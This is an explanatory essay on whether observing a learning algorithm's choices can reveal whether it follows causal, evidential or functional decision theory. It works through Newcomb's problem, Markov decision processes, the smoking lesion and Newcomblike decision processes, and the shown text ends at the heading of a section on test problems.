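# Can behavior show which decision theory a learning algorithm follows?

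## Three decision theories and what it means for a learner to follow one

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it values. It usually represents beliefs as probabilities and values as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability under that option. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all rank options by expected utility, but they differ in which probabilities they use to calculate it.

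An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the probabilities need care. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 0.4 × 100 = 40 for not studying.

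The choice depends on the probability of passing *if he studies*, which can mean either how likely he is to pass once we learn that he studied (the evidential reading) or how likely he would be to pass if something made him study (the causal reading). Both readings favor studying here, but the two probabilities can differ. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

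A learner is an algorithm that changes how it chooses in response to the rewards or data it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, models the learner's environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state comes next and a rule for the rewards. The learner's policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives its action for each thing it may observe. For example, a warehouse robot's policy might be to turn left at a certain junction seven times in ten. An onlooker who records the robot for long enough can estimate that figure, but will find it much harder to tell whether the robot chooses by evidence, by causal effects or by something else. At an ordinary junction the record cannot show which, because all three theories recommend the same turn.

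### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which CDT and EDT disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

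| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A loose statement of Newcomb's problem leaves several ways to avoid the dilemma, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists conditions that rule them out. The predictor must be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. The chooser must know the set-up and have no private information that bears on whether the forecast is correct. Utility must be proportional to money, and only the money from this single episode can count. Neal wrote these conditions for human participants, and the single-episode condition fits learners poorly because they typically learn by facing the same problem repeatedly. A learner that takes one box now to get a better forecast later is solving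 a different problem, in which CDT could also recommend taking one box.

### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw one for Newcomb's problem that includes the chooser's decision rule as well as its action. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

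```
decision rule (D̃) → action (D)     → payoff (U)
decision rule (D̃) → prediction (P) → payoff (U)
```

The decision rule determines how the chooser acts in this situation. With only one decision to make, it amounts to the chooser's policy. The rule affects both the action and the prediction, because the predictor makes its forecast by examining what kind of chooser it faces. Neither the action nor the prediction directly affects the other.

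Suppose the chooser does not know which rule it has and gives each an even chance. Its probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.5. *Conditioning* on an action means updating every other probability as if one had just learned that the action was taken. If the chooser learns that it one-boxes, it can infer that it has the one-boxing rule, and so that the predictor very probably predicted this. The probability of a full box rises to 0.99. The inference follows one arrow backwards, from the action to the rule, and then another forwards, from the rule to the prediction.

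*Intervening* on an action, written do(D = d), means supposing that something outside the system sets the action, which cuts the arrow leading into it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a constant wherever it appears in the other equations. This can change the variable's effects but not its causes. The chooser therefore learns nothing about its own rule under do(D = one-box), and the probability of a full box stays at 0.5.

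We can also intervene one step higher, on the decision rule. Setting D̃ to one-boxing changes everything below it, so the action becomes one-boxing and the probability of a full box becomes 0.99.

### The three formulas

MacDermott and colleagues define each theory by the expected utility it assigns to an option. E stands for expected value, the vertical bar means "given", and Obs is what the chooser has observed before deciding. The chooser picks the option with the highest value, which is an action d or, in FDT, a rule d̃.

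- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

EDT conditions on the action, so it ranks actions by how good the news would be that one had taken them. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01. The two expected utilities are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

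EDT recommends taking one box, and with these sums it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

CDT evaluates an action by intervening on it, which doesn't change the probability p that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it is better by $1,000 whatever p is. This is a dominance argument: one option is better in every possible state of the world, so we don't need to know which state we are in. The student who decided not to study made the same kind of argument, but it failed because his action influenced the state, which doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem.

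FDT intervenes on the decision rule. If the rule is to one-box, the action is one-boxing and the box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the rule is to two-box, the expected payoff is $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who proposed the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the rule as a mathematical function that both the chooser and the predictor's model of the chooser compute. They compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. If the function gave a different output, it would do so in both places. The "do" in FDT's formula is therefore an intervention on a logical fact, rather than on a physical one as in CDT.

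FDT's formula also omits Obs. A chooser following FDT rates rules without first updating on what it has seen, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because nothing the chooser sees gives information about what is in the opaque box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's slightly different original version, the chooser selects only the output for its current observation, rather than the whole rule as in MacDermott and colleagues' version.

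Philosophers have argued over the right answer since 1969 without settling it. One-boxers point out that they leave with more money. Causal decision theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Neal defends two-boxing for any predictor that present technology could produce. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people will choose, not to how they reason, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. An observer trying to identify a learner's theory doesn't need to resolve this dispute, but does need the theories to recommend different choices. Here they differ only in part. EDT and FDT calculate the same two figures in different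 ways, so a learner that takes one box could be following either.

The formulas also require different kinds of evidence, which matters for any agent that has to get its beliefs from data. MacDermott and colleagues note that EDT's quantities can be estimated by observing similar agents face the problem and tallying their payoffs by action. CDT's quantities require an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. A learner's own history of choices and rewards might resemble the tally or the experiment, depending on how much of its behavior the predictor could anticipate. For FDT, nobody has worked out how to discover from observation what would follow if a function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

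### From a choice back to a theory

A decision theory takes in beliefs, values and a set of options, and returns a recommendation. Sjölander represents this in the causal graph with two further variables for each agent, one for the decision theory it follows and one for its subjective model of the world. For an agent that follows EDT or CDT, these two variables together determine the act. Sjölander also allows an arrow from the theory to the model, since an agent that decides by causal effects may think harder about causes. An observer has to infer the theory from the act without seeing the agent's beliefs and values.

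A theory *fits* a learner if, together with some beliefs and values, it recommends every choice that the observer has seen the learner make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a similar idea for human behavior. They model a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. They call the pair compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

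A learner *implements* a theory if the calculation the theory describes produces the learner's choices. This is a stronger claim than saying that the theory fits those choices. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that EDT's formula can be read as a constraint on the probabilities an agent uses to weigh its options, or as a step-by-step procedure that someone could program into a machine. EDT and FDT both fit a lookup table whose entry for Newcomb's problem is "take one box", at least on that problem, yet the table computes no expected utility. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, also separates the question of which decision theories, if any, describe the behavior of an existing AI design from how to build one whose behavior matches a given theory. The paper left open which theory describes current reinforcement learning algorithms.

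Philosophers of science use the term *underdetermination* for cases where the evidence is compatible with more than one rival hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can rule out six oranges, but we cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. A record of a learner's choices can likewise be compatible with more than one decision theory, for two different reasons.

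One reason behavior may not show which theory a learner follows is that the theories may agree on every environment in the record. They agree whenever the learner's action is correlated with other things only because it causes them, which is roughly true of most everyday tasks. More data of the same kind will not help, but a different kind of problem, such as Newcomb's, might. If we know that the learner believes the description of the problem and wants the money, two-boxing is evidence against EDT and FDT, and one-boxing is evidence against CDT.

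The other reason is that we may not know what the learner believes or wants, and then we can't infer its decision theory even from its choice in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is consistent with EDT if the learner thinks the predictor is no better than a coin toss, since two boxes then have an expected value of $501,000 and one box $500,000. It is also consistent with EDT if the learner was already certain that it would two-box. One-boxing then has probability zero, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined, so Yudkowsky and Soares drop such actions from the comparison, which leaves only two-boxing. One-boxing is consistent with CDT if the learner believes, rightly or wrongly, that its action influences the prediction, because its causal graph then has an arrow from action to prediction that ours lacks. CDT also recommends one-boxing if leaving the transparent box untouched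 is worth more than $1,000 to the learner.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in physics in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, but not which. Sometimes it is right to keep the hypothesis and revise an assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, supposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune in 1846. The same approach failed for Mercury because the extra planet did not exist. An observer who defends EDT by supposing that a two-boxing learner distrusts the predictor may be right, as astronomers were about Uranus, or wrong, as they were about Mercury, and the learner's choice alone does not show which.

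Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result of this kind for values. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment completely, so longer observation cannot remove the difficulty. Their proof is simple because it uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the same policy. An observer who considers only CDT, EDT and FDT has already excluded planners like that. The Newcomb examples still work under this restriction, since they use the standard theories and vary only the beliefs and values.

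## Environments in which the theories give the same verdicts

In most of the tasks on which people train learners, a learner's behavior would not show which decision theory it follows, even to an observer who knew exactly what it believed and valued. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a model "dualistic" if nothing about the agent except its actions can affect the environment. They count chess, Go and video games among the tasks that fit this description. With a few further assumptions, CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same actions in all such tasks. An experimenter who wants the theories to recommend different actions has to break one of the assumptions in the proof.

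### The proof for a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learner's task. At each step the environment is in some state s and the learner takes an action a. The learner then gets a reward, which averages R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that R and T depend only on the current state and action, however the learner got there. Suppose that the task lasts a fixed number of steps, and that the learner knows R and T and wants the largest total reward. Write h for the history so far, meaning all the states and actions up to and including the present state. The proof rests mainly on two assumptions:

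- Action-only influence: the learner's policy affects states and rewards only through the actions the learner takes.
- Memory: the learner sees the current state and remembers the history.

We begin by showing that conditioning on an action gives the same probabilities as intervening on it. The learner may be unsure which policy it has, so we let it assign a probability to each possible policy π. Its probability of moving to s′ is then an average over policies:

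```
conditioning:  P(s′ | h, a)     = Σπ P(π | h, a) × T(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)
intervening:   P(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σπ P(π | h)    × T(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)
```

Taking an action can be evidence about which policy one has, so the two sets of weights may differ. But action-only influence makes T the same for every policy, so its average is the same whatever the weights. The learner needs memory to know s. Without it, the learner would have to guess s, and its own action might be evidence about s. EDT also needs every action to have positive probability, because it can't condition on an action that has zero probability.

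Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result, for environments with a hidden state that may affect both the agent's actions and its observations. EDT weights each hidden state by its probability given the history *and the action*, while CDT uses its probability given the history alone. This is the only difference between their forecasts of the next observation, so the forecasts are the same if only one hidden state is possible, or if the action adds no information about the hidden state to what the agent knows from the history.

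EDT and CDT can give the same probabilities for the next state but different expected total rewards, because total reward also depends on what the learner does later. Suppose that a job takes two steps, that working at each step gives a reward of −2, and that finishing gives a reward of 10. The learner thinks there is a 10% chance that its policy is to work at both steps and a 90% chance that its policy is to idle at both. Under EDT, the learner conditions on working now and concludes that it will also work at the second step, so the expected total reward from starting is 10 − 4 = 6. Under CDT, it intervenes on the present action, which leaves the chance that it will work at the second step at 10%, so the expected total reward from starting is −2 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = −1.2. A learner following EDT would therefore start the job and one following CDT would not, even though this is an ordinary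 Markov decision process.

The proof therefore also needs the learner to expect that it will choose well later on. Given that, we can work backwards from the end. At the last step only the immediate reward R(s, a) is at stake, so EDT and CDT pick the same action (ties aside) and agree on the value V(s) of being in each state. One step earlier, both theories value an action at

```
R(s, a) + Σs′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)
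```

with the same T and the same V, so they agree again, and so on back to the first step. In the two-step job, the learner can see that the second step will be worth 10 − 2 = 8 once it gets there. It expects to do it, and starts work under either theory.

This argument does not always apply to one version of EDT that Everitt and colleagues define, because that version conditions on the agent's whole plan of future actions and not only on the next action. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and the agent thinks it would stick to its plan with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Conditional on the agent sticking to its plan, the probability of the first state rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This version of EDT may therefore disagree with CDT even when there is only one hidden state.

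FDT intervenes on the decision rule. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) treats a random policy as a process that performs ordinary interventions on the action, with probabilities that depend on the observed variables. Under action-only influence, setting the rule has no effect beyond causing those actions. If a rule with the highest expected reward picked an inferior action at a history h that it reaches with probability P(h) > 0, we could change only what it does at h and afterwards. The probability of reaching h would stay the same, because it depends only on the environment and the rule's earlier actions, and histories that do not pass through h would be unaffected. Expected reward would therefore rise by P(h) times the improvement at h, so the original rule could not have had the highest expected reward.

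The best rule thus picks the best action at every history it reaches, which is also the action EDT and CDT recommend there. It may do anything at histories it never reaches, but an observer never sees those. This step uses both assumptions again. If a predictor could read the rule, changing the rule's response to h might change the chance of reaching h. If the learner could not tell h from some other history, changing its response to h would also change its response to the other history.

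The proof fails at this point if the learner forgets. Suppose a learner walks past two identical doors and has forgotten the first by the time it reaches the second. It gets a reward of 1 for opening the first door and leaving the second shut, and nothing otherwise. The best action is to open the first door and walk past the second, but no rule available to the learner guarantees both. If it opens each door with probability q, it succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4. Conditioning and intervening also give different results. If the learner is unsure of its policy, conditioning on opening the door in front of it makes it more confident that it opens the other door too, because the same rule governs both. Intervening on this one act does not make it more confident.

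Whether an environment has action-only influence can depend on how the learner models it. Everitt and colleagues show how to convert any model with several hidden states into one with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for every action and observation. EDT behaves the same in both models, but CDT behaves differently if it disagreed with EDT in the original. In the converted model of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing causes the box to be full 99% of the time, so CDT takes one box. Two CDT learners with the same data could therefore choose differently because they use different causal graphs.

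### Christiano's argument and the correction he accepted

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched much the same argument in December 2015, in a comment on a paper that IAFF-User-111 (2015) posted in *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a close relative of FDT that also chooses a policy without first updating on observations. Christiano wrote that EDT and CDT differ only if the choice of policy is non-causally correlated with the environment. In the paper's set-up, as he read it, the policy affected only the actions, so conditioning was the same as intervening. UDT gave the same verdicts too, because what a learner would do after observing X matters only once it has observed X. He named forgetting as a possible exception, since a forgetful learner's decision also affects its beliefs about which state it is in.

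Christiano had assumed a causal model that took a state and an action and returned the next state. IAFF-User-111 replied that the paper's set-up was more general. Its model gave the probability of a whole trajectory (the full sequence of events) given a policy, and such a model can contain correlations that do not run through the actions. Christiano answered "I see; you're right." His argument still holds for models of the kind he had assumed. Bell and colleagues later studied reinforcement learners in environments of the more general kind.

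Christiano also warned that a model's estimates may be inconsistent with each other if the model reflects the learner's uncertainty about what its own algorithm will compute. For example, someone could train one model to predict an average payoff and another to predict the probability of each payoff, and the first model's average may not match the average implied by the second model's probabilities. The proof above assumes that they match whenever it sums over states or policies.

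### Predictors that are barely better than chance

The theories can also agree where the policy does affect outcomes, if the effect is too small to change the decision. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has accuracy r, EDT's expected utilities are:

- one box: r × $1,000,000
- two boxes: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

In Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT recommend taking one box only if (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means that the predictor's accuracy, r, must exceed 0.5005. CDT recommends two boxes at any accuracy. With r = 0.5003, for instance, EDT and FDT value one box at $500,300 and two boxes at $500,700, so all three theories recommend two boxes, even though EDT and FDT treat the prediction as linked to the choice and CDT does not.

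EDT favors taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy, r, exceeds one half plus the ratio of the transparent box's contents to twice the opaque box's prize. With a $1,000,000 prize, the threshold is 0.55 if the transparent box holds $100,000 and 0.95 if it holds $900,000. If it holds $1,000,000 or more, EDT does not favor taking one box even when the predictor is perfect. Everitt and colleagues stress that if the stakes are high enough, a predictor need not be much better than random to create a Newcomblike problem. They suggest that employers who judge how trustworthy their employees are, and parents who guess what their children intend, may already create such problems.

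### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Newcomb's problem with a good predictor separates CDT from EDT and FDT. A second problem in which only EDT gave a different verdict would let an observer tell all three theories apart. The usual candidate is the smoking lesion. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, both among people with the lesion and among people without it. The question is whether someone should smoke if they would prefer to do so whether or not they get cancer.

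Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does. The smoking rate is 90% among people with the lesion and 10% among everyone else. Smoking adds 10 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 100. A smoker has the lesion with probability 0.9 and a nonsmoker with probability 0.1, so EDT values smoking at 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining at −10, and recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 10 with or without the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because a different decision rule would not have changed which genes the person was born with.

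Defenders of EDT reply that this person has already noticed a craving for cigarettes and learns nothing more by giving in to it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name "tickle defense" with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In it, you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box.

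The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that rational people always have something like this available. He thought that a common cause such as the lesion can influence their choice only through their beliefs and desires, which they can know. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Let A be the act, C the common cause, and T a full description of the person's beliefs and desires, which Eells's argument uses as a "metatickle".

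1. Given T, the common cause makes no further difference to the act: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. Someone who knows T gives it probability 1, so T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence runs both ways: P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).

The act is then no evidence about the lesion or cancer. Suppose a person knows they have a craving and that 90% of people with this craving have the lesion. Smoking has an expected value of 10 − 90 = −80 for them and abstaining has an expected value of −90, so EDT recommends smoking. The condition for agreement is the same as in Everitt and colleagues' result, because the agent has now observed the craving.

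By the same reasoning, EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT still recommends taking only one, because it rates decision rules without first updating on what the chooser has learned, including about itself. Self-knowledge can therefore make all three theories agree in the smoking lesion, but only EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem.

One objection is that few agents know themselves this well. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* concedes that smoking becomes evidence of the lesion again for someone who cannot introspect perfectly. Khan notes that Eells also had to assume that the common cause does not act by changing the person's decision rule. This assumption is plausible for smokers but less so for a learner in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be examining that rule. The learner would then need to know its decision rule as well as its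 beliefs and desires.

Brian Skyrms asked how a chooser could acquire the necessary self-knowledge by deliberating. In his model, which Huttegger describes, the chooser starts out unsure what it will do and gradually becomes more confident of whichever act EDT currently favors. A chooser that begins undecided leans toward one box, because one-boxing is still strong evidence of the million. As its confidence grows, its act becomes weaker evidence about the box, so the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts are worth the same, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, and deliberation stops. (A predictor with accuracy 0.5005 produces the same gap.) The chooser ends up almost sure that it will take one box, an act that CDT forbids.

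Huttegger answers that a chooser has no reason to stop deliberating when two acts have equal expected value, so long as its choice is still evidence about the box. If it continues, the difference between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing falls below 0.001. Two-boxing then has the higher expected value, and the chooser becomes certain that it will take both boxes. The theories then conflict only for agents who expect to carry out their decisions imperfectly. This defends the argument against Skyrms's model, but Huttegger assumes rather than derives that further reflection removes the correlation, so a real learner might not behave this way.

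Khan shows that the repair does not work for every problem. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a traveler will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Simple EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably be in whichever city the traveler chooses. CDT favors whichever city the traveler is not about to choose, and one refined version of CDT settles on fleeing with probability 0.474. Huttegger's deliberating evidentialist reaches that answer only under questionable assumptions about how the correlation between choice and prediction fades, although how it fades makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

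The theories can disagree even when agents have perfect self-knowledge, as in an example from Bas van Fraassen. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses the example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Each believes that either of them might slip, deciding to inform but ending up silent, and that their tendencies to slip are correlated though neither causes the other. If one of them ends up silent, that suggests that he slipped and that the other did too. EDT therefore favors silence, because it is evidence that the other prisoner is also silent. The slips do not come from beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing about those does not remove the correlation. Two robots with motors from the same faulty batch could be in this position.

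### Whether a CDT agent can face the smoking lesion

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for AI systems, argues that we cannot put a CDT agent in the smoking lesion problem. Such an agent will smoke. If it knows this about itself, then either it cannot believe the statistics, because it expects others to smoke as it does, or it cannot believe that they apply to it. If everyone in the numerical example were a CDT agent, they would all smoke, with or without the lesion, so 50% of smokers would have it, not 90%.

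Demski treats a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to worlds. Given a procedure, the function returns the world that results when that procedure makes every choice in the problem, perhaps with some randomness. The problem also specifies what the agent believes at each choice. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if those beliefs match the probabilities in the resulting world, given what the agent has observed. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT. Newcomb's problem can be, because a predictor can examine any procedure, and a CDT agent that expects an empty box will usually find one. Demski thinks it is unfair to describe a problem to an agent incorrectly and still expect the right answer, and he is not persuaded by complaints about choices that an agent would never be in a position to make.

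EDT does not fit easily into the smoking lesion problem either. If every EDT agent abstained, smoking would have probability zero and EDT could not evaluate it. One remedy Demski favors is a "trembling hand", which makes the agent take every action with at least a small probability. If the trembles are independent of the lesion, the lesion is as common among EDT agents who smoke by accident as among those who abstain. An EDT agent with accurate beliefs would then not treat smoking as evidence of the lesion, so it would smoke.

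The philosopher David Lewis, one of the main developers of CDT, had taken the contrary view in 1981. He accepted that the tickle defense shows that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also specify what is rational for agents who are only partly rational. Demski answers that an agent's designer would not build in flaws on purpose.

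Which of them is right about a given learner may depend on when we observe it. Early in training, a learner may know little about its own tendencies, like Lewis's partly rational agent. Demski expects agents to learn about their own behavior over time, even if they cannot inspect their beliefs and preferences, and thinks this is enough for the tickle defense to work. But he grants that many learning processes, including Bayesian updating, are not guaranteed to produce calibrated beliefs. A learner that abstains might therefore be following EDT with a poor model of itself, while one that smokes could be following any of the three theories.

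### Random exploration

Trembling hands are routine in reinforcement learning. Many algorithms usually take the action that looks best but pick one at random with some small probability, so that they find out what the alternatives pay. Suppose that a learner explores like this in Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows which action the learner favors but cannot foresee the random draws, and it misreads the favored action 1% of the time. The average payoffs are:

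| | Rounds when it takes one box | Rounds when it takes two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Learner favors one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Learner favors two boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The box is equally likely to be full whether or not the learner takes its favored action. If the learner knows which action it favors, taking two boxes therefore always pays $1,000 more, so EDT now agrees with CDT. FDT compares the results of favoring each action, and still recommends a rule that favors one box. If the learner instead pools rounds from periods when it favored different actions, one-boxing is again evidence that the box is full.

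This works only if the predictor cannot foresee the draws. Ordinary software generates its "random" numbers by a fixed calculation, which a predictor with the learner's code and starting seed could repeat. An exploratory choice of one box would then be evidence that the box is full, and EDT and CDT would disagree again. The draw must also control what the learner does. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2018), called this assumption "implementability" in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* and found it the hardest to accept of the remaining assumptions in his argument that CDT and EDT should agree. Van Fraassen's prisoners violate it, because even if they decided by tossing a coin, a correlated slip might change what they did.

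## Environments that separate the theories

CDT, EDT and FDT can recommend different actions when an environment responds to something about the learner other than its actions. A predictor might respond to the choice the learner is about to make, to what the learner would do in a situation that never arises, or to the code that produces its choices. An observer can learn a good deal about the learner's decision theory from environments that respond to its actual or hypothetical choices, but almost nothing new from environments that respond to its code.

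### What outcomes may depend on

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), which presents a forerunner of FDT, classifies decision problems by what the agent's payoff depends on. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends only on actions the agent has already taken. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also depend on a choice the agent will make later. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the predictor fills the box at 7 a.m. according to a choice the agent makes at 8 a.m.

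In both kinds of problem, agents that make the same choices have the same prospects, however they reason. Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem lacks this property. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so an agent that takes one box because a coin landed heads does worse than one that takes one box after reflection.

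The definition of a decision-determined problem refers only to decisions that the agent is sure to face. We can widen the class by letting payoffs depend on what the agent would do after an observation that it may never receive, and widen it again by letting them depend on the algorithm itself. Each row of this table allows everything in the rows above it:

| Outcomes may depend on | Example |
|---|---|
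| Actions already taken | Chess against an opponent that reacts only to the moves |
| Choices the agent makes or will make | Newcomb's problem |
| What the agent would do after observations it may never receive | Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes |
| The algorithm that produces the choices | A predictor that pays only agents that follow EDT |

Yudkowsky argues that no agent can do better on an action-determined problem than a CDT agent that knows how the problem works. The theories can disagree on decision-determined problems, and if the choice is a matter of degree, they can disagree even when the payoff depends only slightly on a prediction of that choice. Suppose a learner picks a number x between 0 and 100 and earns x − x²/100 dollars, plus ten cents for each unit that an accurate predictor expected it to pick. The choice does not causally affect the bonus, so CDT ignores the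 bonus and recommends 50. EDT and FDT recommend 55, which maximizes 1.1x − x²/100. With a much smaller bonus, the theories would still disagree, but an observer would have to measure the choices very precisely to notice.

An experimenter cannot tell from past payoffs alone which row of the table an environment belongs to. In an example of Yudkowsky's, people with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking vaccine B, but none of them has taken it. Everyone who did take vaccine B was ill for a month, and everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, so the outcome seems to depend only on the choice of vaccine. The experimenter therefore also has to know how the environment determines its payoffs.

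### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues give a formal definition that covers the first three rows. They start from a Markov decision process and let the outcomes depend on the policy too. A *Newcomblike decision process* consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the probability of each next state when the learner takes action a in state s while following policy π
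- a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), which gives a bounded and possibly random reward when that action leads to state s′
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, by which the learner multiplies a reward once for every step it has to wait

A Markov decision process is the special case in which the transition function T and the reward function R do not depend on the policy π. In the general case, T and R can depend on the learner's hypothetical choices as well as its actual ones, because π gives its action probabilities in every state, including states it never reaches.

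Bell and colleagues' main practical example is self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful days might turn out better, because they have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if the car always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and cut it off more often. So the outcome on a given day depends on how often the car's policy makes it drive carefully, as well as on how it drives that day.

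Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, as if the predictor had run the policy once and gone by the result. The expected rewards are:

- taking one box: 10p
- taking two boxes: 10p + 5
- following the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

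Under every policy, taking two boxes yields 5 more than taking one, but the best policy is to take one box every time (p = 1). CDT recommends two boxes, and FDT recommends the policy with p = 1. If the learner knows p, EDT recommends two boxes, as it did for the learner that explored at random. If the learner knows only that p is either 0 or 1, EDT recommends one box, because it values one box at 10 and two boxes at 5.

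In most versions of Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, even if the learner tries to randomize. We can convert those versions into ordinary Markov decision processes, much as Everitt and colleagues do. Bell and colleagues think their own version of the problem is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may be able to work out the probability of each action without foreseeing the particular random draw.

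Two learners with the same policy have the same prospects in a Newcomblike decision process, so the definition excludes environments that respond to the algorithm. Which environments this excludes depends on what counts as a policy. Nozick's predictor, which punishes coin-tossing, responds to the algorithm if a policy is only a final choice. But Bell and colleagues allow random policies, so they could represent this predictor with a reward that drops suddenly when p falls below 1. They mostly set aside environments with such jumps. A predictor that estimated p by running the policy many times could not detect a tiny difference in p, so its response would change smoothly.

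### Four test problems

The verdicts below assume that the learner believes the problem description, cares only about money and is not already certain what it will do. They also assume that the predictor forecasts the action itself, including any randomness in it.

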